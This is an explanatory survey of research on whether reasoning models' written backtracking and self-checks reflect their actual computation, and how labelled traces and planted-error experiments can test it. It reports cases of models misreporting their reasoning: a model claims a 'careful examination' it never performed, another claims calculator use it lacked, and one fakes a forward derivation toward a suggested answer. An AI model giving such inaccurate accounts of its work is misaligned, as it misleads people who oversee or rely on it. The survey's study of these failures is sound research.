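# Whether Reasoning Models' Written Exploration and Self-Checking Reflect How They Solve Problems, and How Labelled Traces Could Test It

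## What a reasoning trace is and what it would mean for it to reflect the computation

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working is the reasoning trace, or trace for short; most of the research literature calls it a chain of thought. It can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*. In the trace, the model may abandon one approach and start another (backtracking), or go back over an earlier result to see whether it holds (a check). Reflection is the wider term for text in which a model re-examines its own reasoning, and it includes both.

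Researchers disagree about how closely this text corresponds to the computation that produces the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that "the model is reasoning like a human would", while Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls the traces "mumblings" whose meaning may be incidental to whatever reasoning took place. Both accept that reasoning models produce correct and sometimes important results. Part of the difficulty is that "corresponds to the computation" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one meaning as if it settled another.

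### How a model writes a trace

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token in the text so far, a transformer computes lists of numbers called activations, which make up its internal state at that position. It does this in a fixed number of stages called layers, each of which computes new activations from those of the layer below. Within a layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the layer as processing information within each position. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

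Because of this loop, the trace is both output and input. If the model writes "17 × 20 = 340", those tokens are fed back into the network as if a user had typed them, and every later position can attend to them. At each layer, later positions can also attend to the activations that the layer below produced at earlier positions. An earlier step can therefore influence a later one through both the written tokens and their activations, but a person reading the trace sees only the tokens.

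Information inside the network only moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that intermediate tokens extend what a transformer can compute. A standard transformer that answers at once provably cannot solve some simple problems, such as deciding whether two nodes in a graph are connected. With a small change to its architecture, and a number of intermediate tokens that grows polynomially with the input, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

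To test how much trained models depend on their traces, He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, erased the traces of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and then had the models answer. Accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the trace's individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it, but shuffling whole sentences didn't lower it at all. A finished trace usually states the answer somewhere, and a model can find it even when the sentences are out of order. So the drop shows how much the model relies on the whole text when it answers, but not which sentences helped it reach the solution. The paper also proves limits on what any transformer can do without its trace, but these theorems don't require the trace to be true or even readable.

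### The "aha moment", and what users get to see

Much of the interest in self-checking goes back to January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response. Although the reward did not mention checking, R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training and came to include verification and alternative approaches, while its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reflections. In the paper's example, an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

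The example is less conclusive than its fame suggests. After the exclamation, the model restates the equation and squares both sides, as it had before, and the printed excerpt ends before the re-evaluation reaches a result, so readers can't tell whether the model had found a mistake. It is also uncertain when self-reflection emerges, because *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites earlier work that found it as early as epoch 0, the start of training. Counting uses of "wait" measures only wording. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders what it has written, so these words help locate reflection but don't show what it achieves.

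DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can run them and read the raw traces. Many commercial products don't show users the raw traces. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning tokens and offers an optional summary instead. Anthropic tells developers that the visible "thinking" text is a summary and never the raw trace, and Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind also withholds raw traces. Summarizing is another step that can lose information. If a summary reads "checked the result", the raw trace may contain ten lines of arithmetic or a single reassuring word. Outside researchers who want to experiment on traces therefore work mostly with open-weight models, and their findings may not apply to the strongest closed models.

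### Three questions that people run together

Researchers usually discuss this under the heading of faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts a common definition, that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". For a trace full of checks, that definition combines at least three questions: whether the text affects the answer, whether it matches what the model represents internally, and whether a written check would detect an error if there were one.

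A trace can affect the answer without reporting how the model arrived at it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot compute directly, and told it that a person had already worked out a particular final answer. They then traced the model's internal features, which are patterns of activation that represent recognisable concepts. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, although its written steps looked like a forward calculation. The next step would multiply the cosine by 5, so the model wrote down as the "cosine" whatever number would produce the suggested answer.

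The opposite case is common on easy questions, where a model may write a sound derivation of an answer it would have gotten right anyway. Lanham and colleagues note that whether reasoning comes before or after the conclusion does not determine whether it is faithful.

A trace could affect the answer through the number of tokens or through their content. A 2024 study from New York University, described in Quanta Magazine, found that meaningless strings of dots could replace a readable trace. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from dots in their own model. The analysis by He and colleagues suggests how both results could be right. Extra tokens without content let a transformer do more computation in parallel but no more steps in sequence, so they can help only on problems that do not need a long sequence of steps.

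Error detection can fail even when the answers to the other two questions are yes. For example, a model might wrongly compute 17 × 24 as 418, have activations that favour 418, write "418 looks right", and answer 418 partly because of that line. The line affects the answer and accurately describes the model's internal state, but it doesn't catch the error.

### Genuine and performed verification

A check counts as genuine verification if its verdict depends on whether the checked result is right and if that verdict affects what the model does next. Performed verification is text that reads as a check but fails at least one of these conditions.

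Two rates make the first condition measurable. The catch rate is the share of wrong results that a check leads the model to reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right results that it leads the model to reject:

catch rate = P(reject | result wrong), false-alarm rate = P(reject | result right).

If the verdict tracks correctness, the catch rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. A check that approves everything scores 0 on both. A check that rejects three results in ten at random scores 0.3 on both, but it would look critical to anyone who counted only how often the model changed its answer. A high catch rate means little by itself, since a model that rejected every result would catch every error.

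Testing the second condition requires comparing what the model does after approving a result with what it does after rejecting one. A model might correctly write "that can't be right" about a number and then use the same number in its final answer, in which case the verdict did not affect the answer.

Both conditions depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, so reading a single trace rarely shows whether they are met. For example, if a result is already right, a check that would have caught an error and one that would not have can both end in "yes, that's correct".

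Exploration needs a similar criterion, since a model can also write out an alternative that it would never have adopted. An alternative counts as explored only if the model would have continued with it had it turned out better. The model can explore an alternative and still reject it, as people do with most of the ideas they seriously try, but the rejection must depend on how the attempt went. An experimenter could test this by editing the trace so that a failed alternative succeeds, then checking whether the model adopts it.

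### Four possibilities for one small check

Suppose a model has correctly written 17 × 24 = 408 in its trace and may or may not go on to check it. There are four possibilities, which differ in what would happen if an experimenter changed 408 to 406 just before any check.

| Possibility | What the trace might contain | After the change to 406 |
|---|---|---|
| The check is carried out in the text | "Let me check: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408. Yes." | The written sum still comes to 408, and the model rejects 406 |
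| The check is carried out internally and reported | "Let me check. Yes, that's right." | The activations register a mismatch, and the model writes that 406 is wrong |
| The check is carried out internally and not reported | No check; the model moves on to the next step | The activations register a mismatch, with or without any visible effect |
| The check is reported and not carried out | Either of the two wordings above | The model approves 406, perhaps after writing 340 + 66 = 406 |

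A genuine check and an empty one can have identical wording, whether written out in full or tersely, so sorting traces by their wording cannot separate them. It also misses checks the model does without writing them down, so a count of written checks could understate how much checking a model does as easily as overstate it.

When the working is written out, it helps to make a second edit that changes the 68 to 78 and leaves 408 unchanged. If the model is adding the numbers it wrote, its total becomes 418 and no longer matches the 408. If the total stays at 408, it came from an internal computation or from copying, not from the written sum. Changing the candidate result to 406 then helps to distinguish between those two.

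A genuine internal check may also miss some kinds of error. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. Suppose a model checked products using only the last digit. If the factors ended in 7 and 4, the product would have to end in 8, so the check would catch a wrong answer of 406 but miss one of 418. A catch rate therefore applies only to the kind of error it was measured on.

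When the researchers in the addition example asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the one. People often cite this as evidence against traces, and it does show that a model's account of its own method can be wrong. But the model gave that account after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first and then used those digits, the text would have been part of the method.

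Some documented cases resemble the first and last rows of the table, though they involve calculations and proofs more than checks. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Lindsey and colleagues could see the model compute the square root of 64, as its text stated, and it reached 8 whatever answer they suggested. When asked for the cosine of 23423 without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, but they say their method is incomplete and might have missed one. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the analysis takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, and reasoning traces run to thousands.

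*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a claimed check. A problem from the Putnam mathematics competition asks for which exponents n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The text contains no such examination. The final answer, n = 1, is correct, so grading only the answer would not have revealed the problem.

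### Hints, biases and the earlier work on faithfulness

Most earlier research on faithfulness instead looked for influences on the answer that the text leaves out. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing worked examples biased towards a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their explanations gave other reasons and never mentioned it.

Lanham and colleagues interfered with the reasoning itself instead of using such traps, for instance by cutting it short or adding a mistake. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. Compared with answering at once, reasoning first changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three of the tasks, but more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Larger models' answers mostly depended less on the reasoning. However, these were ordinary chat models whose reasoning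 averaged four sentences, so it contained little self-checking to study.

Researchers at Anthropic extended the hint method to reasoning models in 2025 and found that the traces often did not mention hints that had influenced the answer. Newer results differ greatly between traces and final answers. In tests of open-weight models, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its traces and in 0.0% of its final answers; for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. The rates also depend on how acknowledgment is detected. Two automatic methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, and they disagreed most on sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

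Without planting hints, Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place lies south of another and then the reverse. They looked for pairs where a model consistently gave the same answer to both questions and argued plausibly each time. The share of such pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37%. Low rates are reassuring about one kind of bias on short factual questions. But Arcuschin and colleagues note that consistent behaviour is necessary, not sufficient, for a trace to match the internal computation.

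These hint and bias experiments don't directly test whether a model's checks work. They look for omissions, where something influenced the answer but the trace doesn't mention it. An empty check is a different failure, in which the trace describes work the model did not do. Researchers can find an omitted hint by changing the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and searching the trace for an acknowledgement. To find an empty check, they can change the result being checked and see whether the verdict changes. A model could pass either test and fail the other. For example, it might acknowledge every hint but approve whatever number it had just written.

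Korbak and colleagues distinguish between cases where a model has to reason in text, because the task takes more steps than its layers can perform, and cases where it merely tends to. A model can use a hint without writing anything, so whether it mentions the hint depends on its tendencies, which training could change without affecting its ability to solve problems. Checking 17 × 24 may also need no writing, but checking a forty-line derivation probably does, so "I've verified this" with no written check deserves more suspicion after the derivation than after the multiplication.

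## How traces are labelled and what the labels record

Researchers cannot tell from a check's wording whether it is genuine, but they have to find the checks in a trace before they can test them, and a single trace can contain hundreds of steps. To label a trace, they divide it into steps and write a codebook, which is a list of categories with definitions. A keyword rule, a person or another language model (called a judge) then assigns a category to each step. Finally, the researchers measure how often two labellers agree. All of these choices affect the final counts, and changing only the judge's instructions can multiply the count of self-corrections several times over.

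### Cutting the trace into steps

Most studies split traces into steps at blank lines, which reasoning models regularly write between paragraphs. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) did this with the output of QwQ-32B and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's traces. The steps were short, averaging 28 to 46 tokens. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model wrote about 95 steps per problem on MATH-500 and 469 on AIME.

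*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) splits traces into sentences instead, because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. A third option is to let the judge choose the boundaries. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models divide each coding trace into stretches of text that each express one action. These stretches can follow the content more closely than blank lines do, but two labellers may disagree about where a step ends before they decide what to call it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) includes an example in which a person split a passage that the model had kept whole.

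Where a trace is cut into steps affects how many checking steps are counted. If a model checks a sum in one paragraph of four sentences, cutting at blank lines gives one checking step and cutting at sentences gives up to four, so two papers can report different amounts of checking for the same text. Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by merging neighbouring steps that have the same label.

### Eight categories, and where they overlap

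Bogdan and colleagues sort sentences into eight categories, which they use mainly to compare how strongly different kinds of sentence affect the answer. The table applies the categories to a short invented trace. The problem is to find the total number of pencils in 17 boxes of 24, plus 6 loose ones.

| Sentence in the trace | Category | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "I need the total for 17 boxes of 24 and 6 loose pencils." | Problem setup | Reading or rephrasing the problem |
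| 2. "I'll multiply first and add the loose ones at the end." | Plan generation | Deciding what to do |
| 3. "17 × 24 is the same as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4." | Fact retrieval | Recalling facts, formulas or details without computing |
| 4. "That's 340 + 68 = 398." | Active computation | Algebra and calculation |
| 5. "Wait, that looks too low." | Uncertainty management | Confusion, re-evaluation and backtracking |
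| 6. "Let me check: 340 + 60 = 400, and 8 more is 408." | Self checking | Verifying earlier steps |
| 7. "So the boxes hold 408, and with the loose ones that makes 414." | Result consolidation | Summarizing or combining results |
| 8. "The answer is 414." | Final answer emission | Stating the final answer |

Sentences 5 and 6 belong to one correction, but they get different labels. Counting only "self checking" would miss the doubt that started the correction, and counting "uncertainty management" would mix doubts with changes of plan, since backtracking has no category of its own. Sentence 6 is also a calculation, and sentence 7 contains one. Bogdan and colleagues account for such overlaps by letting their judge, GPT-4o, give a sentence several labels. Their prompt also includes a ninth label, "unknown", for sentences that fit none of the others.

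In 20 traces from a distilled R1 model, active computation was the most common category at 32.7% of sentences, followed by fact retrieval at 20.1%. Uncertainty management made up 14.0%. These are shares of sentences, so they don't show how many separate episodes of doubt there were.

Bogdan and colleagues adapted their categories from earlier work, while Belkhiter and colleagues built a codebook from the traces themselves. They asked GPT-4o-mini to describe 6,897 steps in its own words, which produced 162 different labels for one model and 179 for another, and then merged these by hand into 13 categories. Their examples show that the borders between categories were uncertain. They put the label "confirmation" under "verification" for the distilled R1 model but under "self-talk" for QwQ-32B. Both decisions may suit the steps in question, but a reader of the finished codebook alone would not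 know that the same label had been put in two categories.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, object to fixed codebooks because they can reflect researchers' theories and miss unexpected behaviour. In their method, a judge compares traces from two models, describes the differences, and keeps adding categories until a simple classifier can identify which model wrote a trace. One category it found was "visualizing" a molecule. The models handle only text, and they had written out the compound's structural formula. The category helps tell the models apart, but its name suggests a mental image that nobody has shown to exist. "Self checking" could mislead in the same way, because the name already implies that the model is checking something.

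### Keyword rules and judges

Once there is a codebook, the easiest way to assign labels is by keyword. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) labels a step as reflection if it contains an expression such as "wait", "verify", "let me check" or "seems right", and as backtracking if it contains one such as "alternatively" or "another approach". *ReflCtrl* (2025) splits traces at blank lines and then uses similar phrases. A keyword rule gives the same result every time. On the pencil trace, it would find sentences 5 and 6. If the model had instead written "340 + 68 is 408, not 398", the rule would miss it, although the correction would be the same. The rule would also wrongly label a sentence about passengers who wait for a train as reflection.

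Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that "wait" and "try again" frequently produced false positives, so the researchers kept their list short and added a judge to find reflection that used none of the listed words. The judge also wrongly classified some responses as self-reflection, particularly long and complex ones.

A long keyword list may also get almost all its matches from one word. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched for 17 expressions, including "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again", but "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections it detected in DeepSeek-R1's output.

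How often a model writes "wait" depends heavily on what it was trained on. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word through the training of open models. In OLMo-3, it was nearly absent after pretraining (0.04 uses or fewer per thousand tokens) and rose to 4.03 after a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that hardly used the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs, and no other reflective opener on their list replaced it. One model fine-tuned on traces had instead learned to start sentences with "but" and "perhaps", so a keyword list made for DeepSeek-R1 would have missed most of its hesitations. A difference in "wait" counts between two models may therefore reflect their training text more than how much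 they re-examine their work.

Judges can detect a correction that uses none of the usual words, but their labels need testing too. Kou and colleagues warn that a judge can reverse a trend in revision that human labellers found. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports, for each model, the gap between the two overall rates of hint acknowledgment given earlier. The higher rate came from keywords combined with judges, and the lower from a separate judge with a stricter standard. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods differed by 30.6 points. For two other models, the separate judge gave the higher rate, so no single adjustment would make the methods agree.

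### Banning the words

If a model needed to write words such as "wait" in order to check its work, preventing it from writing them should make it check less and perform worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (June 2025), using a method called NoWait. They collected frequent words from QwQ-32B's traces, including "wait", "hmm", "check" and "but", and made the corresponding tokens almost impossible for the model to choose.

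With the words banned, QwQ-32B's accuracy changed from 73.33% to 71.33% on AIME 2024 and from 66.67% to 68.00% on AIME 2025, while its output became 16% and 31% shorter, respectively. Both changes in accuracy are small. The drop on AIME 2024 is three answers out of 150, because the researchers ran each of the 30 problems five times. A prompt that tried to make the model skip its reasoning lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 to 46.67%, which suggests that the model needed much of its trace but not the banned words. The ban did more harm to Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images, which lost 7.25 points on one test. Wang and colleagues also noticed that models still reflected under the ban. In one example, Qwen3-32B spotted a false solution to an equation and discarded it.

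Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied reflection by banning the words that mark it. They tested two distilled R1 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on two broad reasoning benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro), AIME 2024, and the school word problems of GSM8K. One version of the ban asked the model in the prompt to avoid the words, and the other blocked them during generation. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

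| Model and benchmark | No ban | Prompt asks the model to avoid the words | Words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

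Blocking the reflective words raised accuracy in five of the eight cases and lowered it in three. The gains were often larger when a model had several attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the 7B model solved 58.8% of AIME problems at least once, up from 48.1%. Blocking arbitrary words such as "near" and "large" gave lower single-attempt scores than blocking the reflective words in every case, so disturbing the model's vocabulary doesn't alone explain the results.

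The gains are harder to interpret partly because the banned words include "I", "we", "let" and "using", so the ban changes ordinary sentences as well as expressions of doubt. Yu and colleagues also stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, whereas the larger models in the NoWait study averaged more than 12,000 on AIME 2024 without a ban. Some of the improvement could come from the ban shortening responses, so that more of them reach an answer before the limit.

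For labelling, the more useful finding is that when Yu and colleagues blocked the words, the 7B model still reflected in almost all the GSM8K responses where it had done so before. A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted the responses by whether the model reflected after reaching an answer, during the reasoning, or not at all. In one GSM8K response, a model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the question and changed its answer. The prompt, by contrast, removed reflection altogether from many of the 7B model's GSM8K responses. On MMLU-Pro, the prompt sometimes made "wait" more frequent, despite asking the model to avoid that word.

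A keyword count can therefore fall to zero while a model still checks its work in writing. But the evidence for this checking is a judge's label, and the judge read the responses without testing whether the checks without keywords would catch an error.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two people can test a set of labels by labelling the same steps and counting how often they agree, but this count can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose they label 100 steps and each calls 10 of them checks, but only 5 of these are the same steps. They also agree that 85 steps are not checks, so their overall agreement is 90%. But they agree on only 5 of the 15 steps that at least one of them called a check.

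Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rate:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example, both would say "check" by chance on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the steps and "not a check" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had called half the steps checks and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

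*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* compared keyword rules with judges and found that every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. The codebook has three categories, including "others". If two methods each put 80% of steps in "others" and 10% in each of the remaining two categories, they would agree on 66% of steps by chance, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.56.

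Published kappas for labels of checking vary widely. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.81 between a person and a judge who labelled 1,000 reflection steps by type, and most of their disagreements were between neighbouring types. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 0.712 for whether a trace contains any backtracking. Exact counts of backtracking were hard to work with, so the study compared how labellers ranked traces by how much they contained.

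Labellers also seem to agree more on whether a check is present than on how good it is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for traces about moral dilemmas, people and a judge reached a kappa of 0.65 on whether verification was present and 0.58 on whether it was strong or weak. Agreement on some labels is much lower. *BiasTrace* (2026), which labels reasoning that leads to biased answers, dropped two categories because their kappas stayed below 0.3.

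Kappa also depends on which labellers are compared. Belkhiter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 1,000 steps five times and found a kappa of 0.780 across the five runs, using a version of the measure for more than two labellers. GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.601 with GPT-4o and 0.392 with Mixtral. Agreement between runs of one model shows that its labels are stable, but the model could be making the same mistake every time.

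Comparisons with human labels can also overstate a model's accuracy. In *ReasoningFlow*, one person reviewed a model's labels on 30 traces and corrected those that seemed wrong. The model's labels scored 0.909 out of 1 on F1, a measure that counts both wrong and missed labels. But the reviewer started from the model's labels and could not change its step boundaries, and the paper acknowledges that a person labelling from scratch would probably agree less.

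### Four prompts for the same texts

The effect of a judge's instructions is clearest in work by Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. In a planted-error experiment, they altered one step in a correct piece of reasoning, removed everything after it and had the model continue. Most of the tests used Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary chat model. They gave each continuation one of three labels:

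- "Silent bypass" means that the model reaches the right answer without remarking on the error.
- "Self-correction" means that it notices the error and recovers.
- "Error followed" means that it continues from the altered step and gets the answer wrong.

Jia and Mu first used a keyword rule that treated "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the planted text sometimes contained such words, and the rule counted them as corrections. On GSM8K, the model often continued with the right number without comment, which the rule did not label as a bypass. When a judge replaced the rule, the share of GSM8K continuations labelled "silent bypass" rose from 41% to 94.5%.

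They then tried four versions of the judge's prompt on the same 15,336 continuations, those not labelled "error followed". The judge labelled 4.0% of them as bypasses under the narrowest definition of a bypass, and 89.2% under the narrowest definition of a correction. Nearly all the rest count as self-corrections, so depending on the prompt, the model would be counted as correcting itself in almost every recovery or in about one in nine.

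The number labelled "error followed" could not change, because Jia and Mu did not give those continuations to the judge again. Their human study is better evidence for that label. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations using written definitions with worked examples. They agreed on 97.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.93 on the three-way label, and never disagreed about whether a continuation had followed the error. However, on BIG-Bench Hard, they changed 14 of 35 sampled cases from the original label of "error followed" to "silent bypass", because the program that read the model's answer had misread it.

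The original labels agreed less often with the annotators' on self-correction. The annotators classed 86 of the 119 sampled continuations originally labelled self-corrections as silent bypasses. Jia and Mu trace most of the difference to one clause in the original prompt. Under that clause, if the planted step gives 7 and the continuation calculates with the correct 3 without comment, the judge should label it a self-correction. The annotators' definition required some sign in the text that the model had noticed the error. The prompt with the narrowest definition of a correction matched the annotators' labels on 84.2% of the continuations available for comparison, compared with 63.0% for the original prompt.

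The original labels put self-correction at 26.9% of all continuations, and the human study indicates that this is too high. The study can't provide an exact corrected rate, because its sample deliberately included many cases on which the prompts disagreed. Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Under the original prompt, a distilled R1 model corrected itself in 46.0% of continuations on MMLU, compared with 36.3% for Gemma. The difference could be real if the prompt overcounts equally for both models, but this hasn't been checked because the annotators labelled only Gemma's text. A published rate of self-correction is hard to interpret without the judge's prompt, and rates obtained with different prompts should not be compared.

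### Proposing a check and carrying it out

Even a careful definition of self-correction does not separate text that proposes a check from text that carries one out. *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (Yin, November 2026) makes this distinction in grading how five chat models judged flawed reports, such as a satisfaction survey answered mainly by an app's most active users. Its rubric has three levels. H1 responses contain no substantive analysis. H2 includes responses that find a flaw or propose a way to verify the claim. H3 responses must carry out a diagnostic, such as a sensitivity analysis or a calculation of what would happen under different assumptions. A separate label records whether the response has a section stating predictions or limits, regardless of how much checking it contains.

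Some prompts included a seven-step protocol that required the models to audit the data and verify key results by another method. Among the four larger models, all 60 responses to prompts with the protocol had the required kind of section, compared with none of the 60 responses to a plain prompt. But only one response in each group reached H3. The protocol changed how the responses looked without making the models carry out more of the checks the rubric required.

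These were chat models' responses to three tasks, so the rates don't transfer to reasoning models. Two other language models assigned the labels, and one initially gave H3 to six of the 60 protocol responses while the other gave it to one. Their overall agreement on these levels was 97.3%, but kappa was only 0.624 because nearly all responses were at a single level, which makes agreement by chance about 93%.

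H3 does not mean that a check was right or useful, either. One response reached H3 by calculating a margin of error for the survey, but it gave 0.032 where its own formula gives about 0.035. Even a correct margin would not have accounted for the excess of active users. An H2 response to another task correctly pointed out that a report on successful startups needed to include failed ones. The rubric separates promises to check from attempts, so a trace that says "let me verify this" and moves on would count as a promise. This distinction does not show whether an attempt could have caught a mistake.

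### What agreement can establish

Labellers can agree on what a text contains and still have no evidence about how the model produced it. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the planted step wrongly evaluates "not true" as true. The continuation uses the correct value without mentioning the error and reaches the right answer. This counts as a self-correction under the original prompt but as a silent bypass under the annotators' definition. The model may have registered the false claim internally and rejected it, or it may have worked from the original expression without using the claim. Both would produce the same text, so the annotators' agreement on a label doesn't show which one happened.

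Likewise, two people could reach a kappa of 1 on "self checking" even if only half of the sentences with that label reported a real internal comparison. High agreement shows that people apply a label consistently, not that the steps with that label share a computation. Yin and colleagues treat recurring patterns of labels in their coding traces as regularities in the text, not as direct evidence of the model's hidden mechanisms.

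Low agreement is still a serious problem for any experiment that starts from labels. If labellers cannot agree on which steps are checks, the steps removed from a trace as checks will depend on whose labels are used, and so will the interpretation of any effect on the answer.

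## How often written reflection changes the answer

Once the reflection in a trace is labelled, the simplest way to test whether it does anything is to compare the model's answer before and after it. This test needs no access to the model's internals, so researchers have run it on a large scale. In the great majority of cases, reflection leaves the answer unchanged. We can't judge the checks from this result without knowing how many of the answers were wrong to begin with.

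### Following the answer through a trace

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected traces from eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. Each model wrote 3,427 traces. A language model then extracted the candidate answers, meaning those stated before the final one, from every trace, line by line. Kang and colleagues counted all text between one candidate and the next as reflection, whatever its wording. A program marked each candidate as right (T) or wrong (F), which gives five types of transition: T→T, T→F, F→T, F→F with the same wrong answer, and F→F with a different one.

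The answer stayed the same in over 90% of reflections. Reflections that changed a wrong answer to a correct one (F→T) mostly made up less than 2%. On average over the five problem sets, each model's final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than its first candidate answers. The paper reports that this gain took 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, although the token counts in its appendix give about 15% to 41%.

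Part of the 90% results from how reflections were counted. The extractor was told to record an answer again each time it was restated in the trace, so "m + n = 38" followed by "So the answer is 38" counts as a T→T reflection even with no checking in between. A single correction also makes up a smaller share of the reflections in a longer trace. Magistral-Small, one of the eight models, averaged 9.32 candidates per trace on MATH-500, or about eight reflections. If the first candidate in such a trace were wrong and all the others correct, seven of the eight reflections would still be T→T.

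Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers avoids this problem, because each trace counts once. The table gives the figures for Qwen3-8B. The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Problem set | Candidates per trace | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.27 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2% |
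| AIME 2025 | 3.72 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9% |
| AMC | 5.77 | 91.6 | 92.8 | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 6.10 | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 6.94 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67% |

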